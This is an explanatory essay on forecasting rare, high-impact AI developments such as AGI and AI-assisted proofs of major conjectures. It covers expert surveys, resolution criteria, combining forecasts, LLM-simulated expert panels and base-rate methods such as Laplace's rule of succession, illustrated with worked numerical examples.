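# Forecasting rare, high-impact AI developments whose timing is uncertain

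## What counts as a rare, high-impact AI development

A rare, high-impact AI development is an event that has few or no precedents, would have large consequences, and can be described in advance without knowing when it will happen. The best-known example is human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many fields, at least as well as people. Other examples are an AI proving a famous mathematical conjecture and a disaster in which AI causes mass deaths, for example by a cheap model helping someone design a toxin. Forecasters approach such events with expert surveys, past frequencies, trend lines and models of how the technology develops.

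### Whether, when and how large

Forecasting one of these events means estimating whether it will happen at all, when it will happen if it does, and how large its effect will be. Public argument tends to reduce these three estimates to a single year.

One person may doubt that engineers will ever build human-level AI, while another may be sure they will but have no idea in which decade. The effects of building it are a separate question. *AGI as a Black Swan Event*, a LessWrong essay by Stephen McAleese (2022), counts human extinction and permanent control of the world by a single power among the possible extremes. At the mild end, firms might take years to start using a system that could do most jobs, so it helps to distinguish technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, as Sarma and colleagues do.

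An AI may never prove a given conjecture, because the statement is false, because it is true but out of reach, or because a human mathematician proves it first. Even someone who knew the exact date of a proof years ahead could not tell from the date what effects it would have. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers spread along the number line, is an example. It now has an AI-assisted proof, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), Sophie Schmieg put the consequences for cryptography at "nothing at all". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the result will arguably not change many people's lives, though it confirms hundreds of theorems that mathematicians had proved on the assumption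 that the hypothesis was true. Yates also expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest of mental pursuits.

Defining a disaster requires a threshold for its size. "Mass deaths" has to mean at least some number of deaths, and most thresholds one might choose would include both an accident that kills ten thousand people and one that kills a billion. A disaster can also happen more than once, unlike the first proof of a conjecture.

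Multiplying the estimates gives the expected harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official gives a certain kind of accident a 50% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, a 20% chance of happening in the next ten years. The chance of the accident within ten years is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If it would kill 1,000 people, the expected toll for the decade is 100, and if it would kill a million, the expected toll is 100,000. Raising the 20% to 30% would multiply the expected toll by only 1.5, while the uncertainty about size spans a factor of 1,000. Size is often the larger uncertainty when sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are frequent enough to dominate the average. The multiplication needs some care because date and size are seldom independent. The same accident may do less harm after ten years of preparation than it would tomorrow.

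### Black swans and grey swans

Writers on AI often call such events black swans, a term from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan*. People in the Old World believed all swans were white until they learned of the black swans of Australia. Taleb's black swans have three features. They are outliers, because nothing in the past convincingly points to their possibility. They have an extreme impact. After they happen, people invent explanations that make them seem predictable. His examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the spread of the internet and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The third feature makes it hard to judge old forecasts fairly, because people who missed the event will seem to have ignored obvious signs.

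A grey swan is a rare, high-impact event of a kind that people can foresee, though they can't foresee its timing or effect. Taleb's *Glossary* to *The Black Swan* gives earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes as examples. People can partly take these events into account but can't work out all their properties or calculate them precisely. *Swans Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article from GARP, an association of risk managers, quotes a shorter definition that calls grey swans "modelable extreme events" and black swans "unknown unknowns".

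Writers use the term "black swan" loosely. Kolt's 2024 law review article on AI, *Algorithmic Black Swans*, applies it to catastrophic tail events in general, including ones that policymakers ought to anticipate, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic. An article that Stuff republished from The Conversation in November 2025 instead calls the same pandemic a grey swan, because the world had seen pandemics before and still failed to prepare. *Safety Engineering*, Hendrycks's chapter in a textbook on AI safety, stays closer to Taleb's usage, describing black swans as "essentially unpredictable unknowns".

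The Stuff article's view of COVID-19 fits Taleb's definitions better. The article also lists grey swans for AI: terrorists who design drone swarms with cheap open models, a court ruling that forces companies to stop developing their models, and a free model that wipes out the profits of the industry's leaders. A forecaster can write a question about any of these, but not about a true black swan, because nobody has thought of it beforehand.

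### The dispute over human-level AI

McAleese models the creation of AGI as a black swan. Its date and effects would be hard to predict, its impact might have no precedent, and past experience would be a poor guide. McAleese points to experts who misjudged earlier breakthroughs. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and Wilbur Wright put powered flight 50 years away two years before it happened. McAleese can say with high confidence that an unseen reader is between one and two metres tall, because many past heights are known and they cluster around an average. A technological breakthrough often happens only once, so it can't be forecast from past cases in this way. McAleese also thinks the first AGI will probably have strengths and weaknesses so unlike a person's that people may fail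 to recognise it.

A commenter under the essay, Shmi, objected that people had predicted AGI "for ages" and were missing only its exact shape and timing. That is a fair description of a grey swan, and the field's history supports the objection. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2025), some form of human-level intelligence has been the goal since the field began 70 years ago. In *NASSIM TALEB*, a Business Insider piece criticising the bank Société Générale's quarterly chart of "Black Swan" risks, Udland (2014) argued more generally that an event cannot be a black swan once someone has acknowledged that it is possible. McAleese half concedes this, calling AGI a known unknown and adding that black swans are usually unknown unknowns. The defence of calling AGI a black swan is that "AGI" is a deliberately vague name for a range of possible systems, and nobody knows which of them will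 come.

The objection seems right about the arrival of human-level AI itself, but it weakens the rest of McAleese's case less. People can hear of an event without expecting it. Rutherford had heard of atomic power, which he called moonshine, but he still did not expect the chain reaction. AGI could also be a grey swan with black swan consequences, because a person may expect AGI in general but be unprepared for the particular consequence that turns out to matter.

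Taleb's definition of a black swan depends on the observer. In a footnote in *On the Plumage of Birds*, he writes that a black swan is "not an objective phenomenon": the attacks of 11 September were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Similarly, a research team that has watched an unreleased model improve for months will not be surprised by an announcement that astonishes everyone else. "Black swan" therefore describes an observer's expectations as well as an event, and anyone who uses the label should be ready to say whose expectations they mean. In another footnote, Taleb adds that it is also a black swan when something people highly expected does not happen. A long stagnation in AI would qualify for an investor who was certain that AGI would arrive by a given year.

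People still need to estimate the probability of an AI disaster even if they call it a black swan. A government that uses the term and then spends nothing on the risk is acting as though the probability were close to zero. Taleb advises adjusting to the existence of black swans instead of trying to predict them. McAleese, replying to another commenter, thinks this is inadequate for AGI and recommends imagining a wide range of scenarios to turn unknown unknowns into known ones. This would turn black swans into grey swans, but only for the scenarios people manage to imagine.

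### How forecasters state and check an estimate

An example with invented figures introduces a few forecasting terms. Two people are forecasting when a much-delayed railway station will open. Each gives a *date distribution* rather than a single year. A date distribution gives the probability that an event will have happened by each future year.

| Station open by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
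|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 35% |
| 2029 | 50% | 50% |
| 2034 | 80% | 60% |
| Ever | 90% | 70% |

The *median date* is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A and B both have a median date of 2029, but A gives the station a 90% chance of ever opening and B gives it 70%. B also expects it to open sooner, if it opens. Assuming it does, B's chance of an opening by the end of 2029 is 71% (50/70), and A's is 56% (50/90). The median date hides both disagreements because it combines whether the station will open with when. Someone who gave the station only a 40% chance of ever opening would have no median date.

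A *base rate* is how often events of a chosen kind have happened in the past. If 30 of a country's last 40 new stations opened late, the base rate for late openings is 75%. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the next station can start from that estimate.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone who gave each of 100 predictions a 70% probability is well calibrated if about 70 came true, and overconfident if only 50 did.

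A *superforecaster* is a person with a top record in forecasting tournaments on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, such as whether a certain government will fall before the summer. Success on these questions is not enough to establish whether that person can also predict when a technology that does not exist yet will be developed.

### Few past cases and slow answers

All of this works well for rain. A weather forecaster has decades of daily records for base rates, issues a new probability every day, and learns the next day whether it rained. A few hundred days are enough to identify a forecaster who says 70% when they should say 50%.

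Human-level AI has no precedent from which to calculate a base rate. A forecast of its probability by some distant year may take decades to resolve, and that single outcome cannot show whether 60% was a better estimate than 80%. Mathematical conjectures are easier to forecast because many have been settled and how long each stood open is on record, though most of these records predate mathematicians' use of AI. For an AI disaster with mass deaths, forecasters can use the records of other dangerous technologies, but they then have to argue about how closely AI resembles them. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's weaknesses.

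Even a long run of past cases can mislead. McAleese retells Taleb's story of a turkey that predicts each day that it will be alive the next, and grows more confident each time it is right, until it is slaughtered at Christmas. The turkey would score very well as a daily forecaster, because only its last prediction is wrong. But its evidence all came from a routine that was about to end, and more evidence from that routine would not have helped it predict the slaughter.

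Disasters pose a further problem because a forecast of disaster, unlike a forecast of rain, can change the outcome. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb imagines a legislator who passes a law requiring locked, bulletproof doors on every cockpit, effective 10 September 2001. The 11 September attacks never happen, the airlines resent the cost, and the legislator retires feeling like a failure. Similarly, if people believe a forecast of an AI disaster and prevent it, the record looks much the same as if the disaster had never been going to happen.

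## Defining the event and asking forecasters when it will happen

Nobody can check a forecast about human-level AI unless the forecaster and the judge have the same event in mind. Forecasters therefore write *resolution criteria*, the rules the judge will use to settle the question. For an AI capability, the rules have to specify at least what the system must be able to do, how much it may cost to run, who decides whether it has succeeded, and the deadline.

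### A question that fixes all four

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of experts and superforecasters about the future of AI. Its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, measured against human performance in 2025, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The answer is yes if more than half of LEAP's own panelists agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

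Changing any of these clauses could change the date. Without the 2025 baseline, the standard would rise as people learned to work with AI. The cost limit rules out a system that needs a whole data centre to replace one accountant. The word "non-physical" excludes manual tasks, so AGI under this definition could arrive before robots can wire a house.

Even careful organisers can define an event inconsistently. A footnote in the same article describes AGI as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, and the footnote has no cost limit. The date given in the body of the article is therefore not a forecast of AGI as the footnote defines it.

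The institute has planned LEAP's surveys only through 2028, so the panel that serves as judge may no longer exist for most of the period up to 2100. Respondents have to imagine what such a panel would say.

A question about a disaster also needs a rule for deciding what caused it. LEAP's ninth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises, included a question about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Those thresholds define the event's size, but someone still has to decide whether AI drove it. That could be hard if, say, doctors in several hospitals had followed bad advice from the same chatbot over many months. It might also be unclear whether this was one event or dozens.

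### Two definitions, 69 years apart

Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe two questions about when human-level performance would be feasible. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both cover whether engineers could build the machines, regardless of whether anyone would use them.

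The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and a 50% chance of the second by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but its forecast date was 69 years later. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

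Grace and colleagues don't know why answers to the two questions differed. Only the first question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the second, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon's day may make people notice obstacles they miss when asked about "every task." In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Others may have thought the second question was about adoption, despite the instructions.

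The two definitions produced a gap between forecasts that was larger than the change in either forecast from the summer of 2022 to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Over that period, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for occupations moved 48 years earlier. "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is therefore a fair summary of the answers to only one of the survey's questions.

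### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP began in June 2025 to collect forecasts that could later be scored. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

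Who agrees to join can skew a panel like this. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list and found that their main results did not change.

The organisers' attempt to write scoreable questions caused a problem in the first survey. One question described three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. People may still disagree in 2030 about which one came true, so the organisers asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this forecast of panelists' choices as a 23% chance that the world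 would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

A candidate's expected share of the vote is different from their probability of winning. A pollster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure they will win the election. On the LEAP question, two people with very different beliefs could both have answered 23%, as these invented figures show.

| | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
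| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 30% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | 95% | 65% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 15% | 5% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

A's figure in the last row is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15%, and B's is 0.30 × 65% + 0.70 × 5%. B thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as A does, but thinks the panel is less likely to recognise it if it happens.

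Critics pointed out the problem, and the institute corrected the report. According to the revised text, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question correctly, but it doesn't fix the answers of panelists who misread it. The question was more than three pages long, mostly scenarios. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering as if it asked for a probability, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

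The organisers defended the design on the grounds that opinions about how fast AI has progressed can't be scored objectively, while votes can be counted. That is a reasonable argument for asking about votes, though they could also have asked each respondent for their own probability. The later AGI question keeps the vote and avoids the error, because respondents give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which either happens or doesn't. The answer still combines a belief about whether AGI will arrive with a belief about whether the panel will say so.

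### When a proof counts as a solution

Forecasters have to choose a rule for settling a forecast even in mathematics, which ought to be the easiest field because a proof is either valid or not. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and AI helped to solve two of them in the autumn of 2026.

The Navier–Stokes problem concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says its agents reached their solution on 5 September (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). It took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced the formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

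The prize has a much slower timetable. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires that a solution first appear in a refereed mathematics publication, or in an outlet that the institute accepts under relaxed conditions. At least two years must then pass, and the institute, which is the sole judge, must find that mathematicians worldwide generally accept the solution. It can then appoint a committee of at least three people to examine the solution, and it may still award nothing. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have awarded the prize before 20 November 2028.

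On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, acknowledged that the rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed. But it defended their principles on the grounds that the prize is meant to reflect both a proof's correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding it.

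Two forecasters could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether AI had helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026. The answer is yes if a machine-checked proof is enough and no if the criterion is a prize. A question that requires a prize may stay open for a long time. Grigori Perelman put a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026). The question might also never resolve as yes. OpenAI has said it will not seek the Navier–Stokes prize, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The institute does not take submissions, but it can't consider an award unless someone publishes the solution in a suitable outlet.

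"Solve" is also ambiguous about which answers count. For Navier–Stokes and for P versus NP, a question about the limits of efficient computation, a proof in either direction can count as a solution under the rules. For the other problems, a counterexample may earn the full prize, or only a small award if a slightly altered version of the problem remains open. A question-writer who has a particular answer in mind therefore needs to specify it.

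Someone who wants to know what AI can do should probably use the machine check. The prize is better for forecasting when mathematicians will have absorbed the result, although it also depends on journal schedules and the institute's discretion.

### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

A panel's answers also depend on how the organisers ask for a date distribution. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely machines were to reach a milestone within given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for that likelihood to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

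Anyone with a settled view would describe the same curve whether given fixed years and asked for probabilities, or given fixed probabilities and asked for years. A person who gives a 50% chance within 20 years should also say "20 years" when asked for the 50% point. But the two groups' answers differed widely. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years from 2023, in 2057, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, in 2040.

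Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The published median of 2047 therefore combines both, and a survey that used only one would have reported a noticeably different year. The framing effect does not explain the change since 2022, because even the longer of the two figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

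### From three answers to a curve

Each person's three answers cover only part of their distribution of dates, so Grace and colleagues estimated the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times. Two numbers, shape and scale, determine each curve, and a computer picks the pair that brings the curve closest to the three points. The chance starts at zero today and rises towards 100% as the years pass.

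Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting the curves and combining them take judgement. Much can depend on the fit. Suppose a respondent gives the event a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50. A gamma curve with an average wait of 95 years comes close, at 10%, 19% and 41%. It reaches 50% after 66 years, so the analyst would record a median 16 years beyond the last date the respondent considered.

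Now suppose the respondent thinks there is a 40% chance that the event will never happen. A curve that levels off at 60% can pass through 11%, 20% and 38%, which fits the answers nearly as well, but it does not reach 50% until about 90 years from now. The analyst can't determine from the three answers which curve is right. A gamma curve always rises toward 100%, so an analyst who uses one assumes that the event will happen eventually, even for respondents who doubt it.

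Medians far in the future are especially doubtful for this reason. The 2116 median for full automation lay 93 years ahead, but respondents who were given fixed years usually gave no probability for any date more than 50 years ahead, so much of that result must come from the assumed shape of the curves. The survey is better evidence that many researchers thought full automation was far off than it is for the year 2116.

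### Combining the forecasters

After collecting each forecaster's curve, survey organisers have to combine the curves. Grace and colleagues averaged all the respondents' probabilities for each year, then found the year in which the average reached 50%. LEAP's organisers usually report the median answer.

The method of combining forecasts matters most when opinions are lopsided. Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 1%, 10% and 50% by a certain year. The mean is about 20% and the median is 10%. Some analysts instead take the geometric mean of the odds, multiplying the three odds together and taking the cube root, which gives a probability of about 9%.

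The gap between the median and the mean can be larger for a rare disaster. If nine forecasters out of ten say 0% and the tenth says 50%, the median is 0% and the mean is 5%. The median protects the result from one careless or eccentric answer, but it would also hide a warning from the one person who had noticed something real. Someone preparing for disasters should therefore look at the spread of answers before relying on either number.

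The spread itself has two sources. Forecasters may disagree with one another, or each may be unsure. Statisticians separate the two with a rule called the law of total variance, in which variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Two forecasters might give date distributions centred on 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The variance within each forecast is the square of that, or 25. Each centre is 10 years from their joint average of 2045, so the variance between the forecasts is 100. The total variance is 125, and 80% of it comes from disagreement between the forecasters. A second pair might both centre their forecasts on 2045, each with a standard deviation of about 11 years. Their total variance would be about the same, but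 none of it would come from disagreement.

The first pair should discuss their forecasts, because at least one of them may know something the other has missed. The second pair already agree, and only new evidence about AI would narrow their forecasts. LEAP's experts were between these two cases. For the questions on which experts could state a range, Murphy and colleagues pooled all the experts' distributions into one and attributed 49% of the variation to doubt within individuals and 51% to disagreement between them. They caution that the pooled distribution may not be the most accurate forecast, since mixing well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one.

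Forecasters can disagree widely even when the confidence interval around their average forecast is narrow. Grace and colleagues explain that the 2023 survey had a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 survey because its sample was larger, not because opinions had converged. In a reanalysis that combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

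### What LEAP's 2050 means

In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under the definition above. Assuming this would happen before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 forecast is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, so it is not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 accounts for the 20% chance that the panel will not agree by then.

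| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation puts the superforecasters' overall chance by 2047 at 40% too. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). The conditional curve is at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so if it rises steadily between those dates, the overall median falls around 2057, seven years after the headline figure.

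These results are approximate, because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the products. Imagine a panel of three:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Second forecaster | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third forecaster | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, as it does for LEAP, but the median of the forecasters' own overall chances is only 16%. The invented panel is an extreme case, and the gap will usually be smaller in real panels. Still, an analyst who has the individual answers should multiply each forecaster's answers first and then take the median. If only the published medians are available, "the late 2050s" is a safer summary than 2057.

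### AI systems as panelists

Human panels are slow. Three rounds of the Delphi method, a standard way to run them, usually take three to four months. In this method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts independently give estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaced the experts and the facilitator with language models, and gave each model on the panel the same evidence and a different professional persona.

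Panels of simulated experts mostly estimate quantities with no known answer, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested theirs on quantities whose answers are known. They took AI agents' published success rates on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, hid one rate at a time, and had a panel of five estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulating the experts, the estimates were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the remaining agents' rates. The panels' accuracy depended on real evidence, since most of it disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks.

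The simulated experts' ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Anyone who used such a panel to estimate a distribution of dates would have reason to widen its ranges.

Lorenz and Fritz also reran three studies that had used human experts, two on AI and cybercrime and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. In a study of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, one large gap arose because a question was ambiguous and the two panels had answered it under different assumptions about what was given. When the researchers clarified the wording and ran the simulated panel again, the estimates became consistent. Testing draft questions may be one of the best uses of simulated panels, since repeating a human study to fix one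 ambiguous question would usually be too expensive. A question-writer could try a draft on a simulated panel and check the panel's reasoning for misunderstandings before any human expert sees the question.

It is less clear that skill on short-range questions carries over to forecasting the date of AGI. Simulated and human panels differed most on long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. On one set of cybersecurity tasks, the simulated panel made its largest errors when the hidden agent was better than every agent in the evidence. A forecast of AGI also concerns a system more capable than any the panel has seen. Newer models have surpassed the ones Lorenz and Fritz used and may extrapolate better, but higher scores on short-range questions alone would not show that they do.

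Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that human superforecasters stay accurate, but it covers only several years, while the AGI question runs for more than seventy. Agreement between a simulated panel and a human one would not prove that either is accurate. Language models learn from what people have written, including published forecasts of AGI, so the two panels may share the same mistakes.

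## Estimating timing from base rates

A forecaster can estimate a probability distribution over dates for an event that has never happened, using either how long people have already waited for it or how long similar events took. Neither method requires a theory of how the event will come about.

### The hazard rate

The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If a light bulb that still works today has a 1% chance of failing tomorrow, its hazard rate is 1% a day.

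If the hazard rate is constant at h per year, the chance that the event has still not happened after t years is exp(−ht). The chance that it has happened by then is therefore

1 − exp(−ht)

At a constant rate of 2% a year, the probability that the event happens is 18% within 10 years and 63% within 50. Adding up 2% for each of the 50 years would give 100%, which is too high because each year's 2% applies only if the event has not already happened.

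One way to estimate h is to take a base rate from a *reference class*, a set of past cases. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used the dates when conjectures listed on Wikipedia were posed and settled. The share still open at each age closely fits a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years, which means that half of the conjectures open at any age would be settled within the next 117 years. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by 117 gives a hazard rate of about 1/169, or 0.6% a year.

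Bergal warns that the estimated rate could be too high if people are more likely to remember an old conjecture once someone has solved it, or too low if conjectures become famous because they are unusually hard.

### The rule of succession

A forecaster with no reference class can use the length of time a development has gone without happening. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a series of trials that all have the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial.

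For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that another failure follows the first n, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the next trial succeeds is whatever remains:

1/(n + 2)

Laplace's *rule of succession* estimates the probability of success on the next trial by adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure, and taking the share of successes.

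Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). It had been open for 167 years when the proof came in November 2026. If each year counts as a failed trial, the rule gives a chance of 1/169, or about 0.6%, of a proof in the next year. This matches Bergal's rate only because of the hypothesis's age. For a conjecture 20 years old, the rule gives 1/22, or 4.5%, while Bergal's rate is still 0.6%.

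A forecast for the next 40 days needs shorter trials, and the length of a trial affects the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and estimates a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten failed yearly trials and gets 48%. They disagree because Laplace's rule assumes a 50% chance of success on the first trial, and a 50% chance in the first year implies a much higher earthquake rate than a 50% chance in the first decade.

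Sevilla and Erdil solve this by dividing time into ever smaller trials. After n failures, the chance that the next m trials also fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If the n failures cover T years, the next t years contain nt/T trials of the same length. As the trials get shorter and n grows, the chance of no success approaches T/(T + t). The chance of success within a further t years, after T years without one, is therefore

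t/(T + t)

Forty days is 0.11 years, so the chance for the Riemann hypothesis was 0.11/167.11. That is about 0.065%, or 1 in 1,500.

The formula also gives a full date distribution, which differs from the one for a known hazard rate.

| Within | Known rate of 1/169 a year | No success in 167 years, rate unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| 50 years | 26% | 23% |
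| 167 years | 63% | 50% |
| 500 years | 95% | 75% |

The two columns diverge because someone who doesn't know the rate should lower their estimate of it with each year that passes without the event. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this uncertainty is enough to give things with longer pasts longer expected futures, even if their true hazard rates never change. The formula always puts the median date as far in the future as the starting date is in the past. Like the gamma curves fitted to survey answers, it assumes that the event will happen eventually.

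Sevilla and Erdil extend the formula to events that can recur, such as disasters. If an event has happened S times in a fixed period of T years, the chance that it does not happen in the next t years is (T/(T + t)) to the power S + 1. If a 50-year record contains two accidents, the chance of at least one more in the next 10 years is 1 − (50/60)³, or 42%.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied the same reasoning to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between one-third and three times its current age again, or roughly 3 to 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of Gott's rule, objects to applying it regardless of what else one knows. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. The rule would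 give it a 50% chance of coming down within another month, even though we know that most buildings last much longer.

### Changing the clock

For the T in the formula, a forecaster could measure past and future research effort instead of years, since conjectures are settled by people working on them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recommends this for problems whose difficulty is unknown even to the nearest factor of ten. Each doubling of total effort then has roughly the same chance of success, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years is about as likely to succeed as going from 10 to 20.

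Suppose AI systems make it possible to do as much work on a conjecture in the coming year as everyone has done on it so far. Then t equals T, and the formula gives a 50% chance of a solution. If the work is spread evenly over the year, the chance of a solution in the first 40 days is 10%, about 150 times the figure based on calendar time.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. A forecaster may think that 167 years of human failure is weak evidence about what AI can do, and count only the three years in which people have seriously tried to use AI on the problem. These are the results for the coming year. All the figures except the 167 years are invented.

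| What the forecaster counts | Past failure | Coming year | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1859 | 167 years | 1 year | 0.6% |
| Years of serious attempts with AI | 3 years | 1 year | 25% |
| Effort, growing slowly | all past effort | 10% as much | 9% |
| Effort, growing very fast | all past effort | the same again | 50% |

A forecast based on this formula depends almost entirely on the unit it counts in and the date it starts counting from, so a reader needs to know both to judge it.

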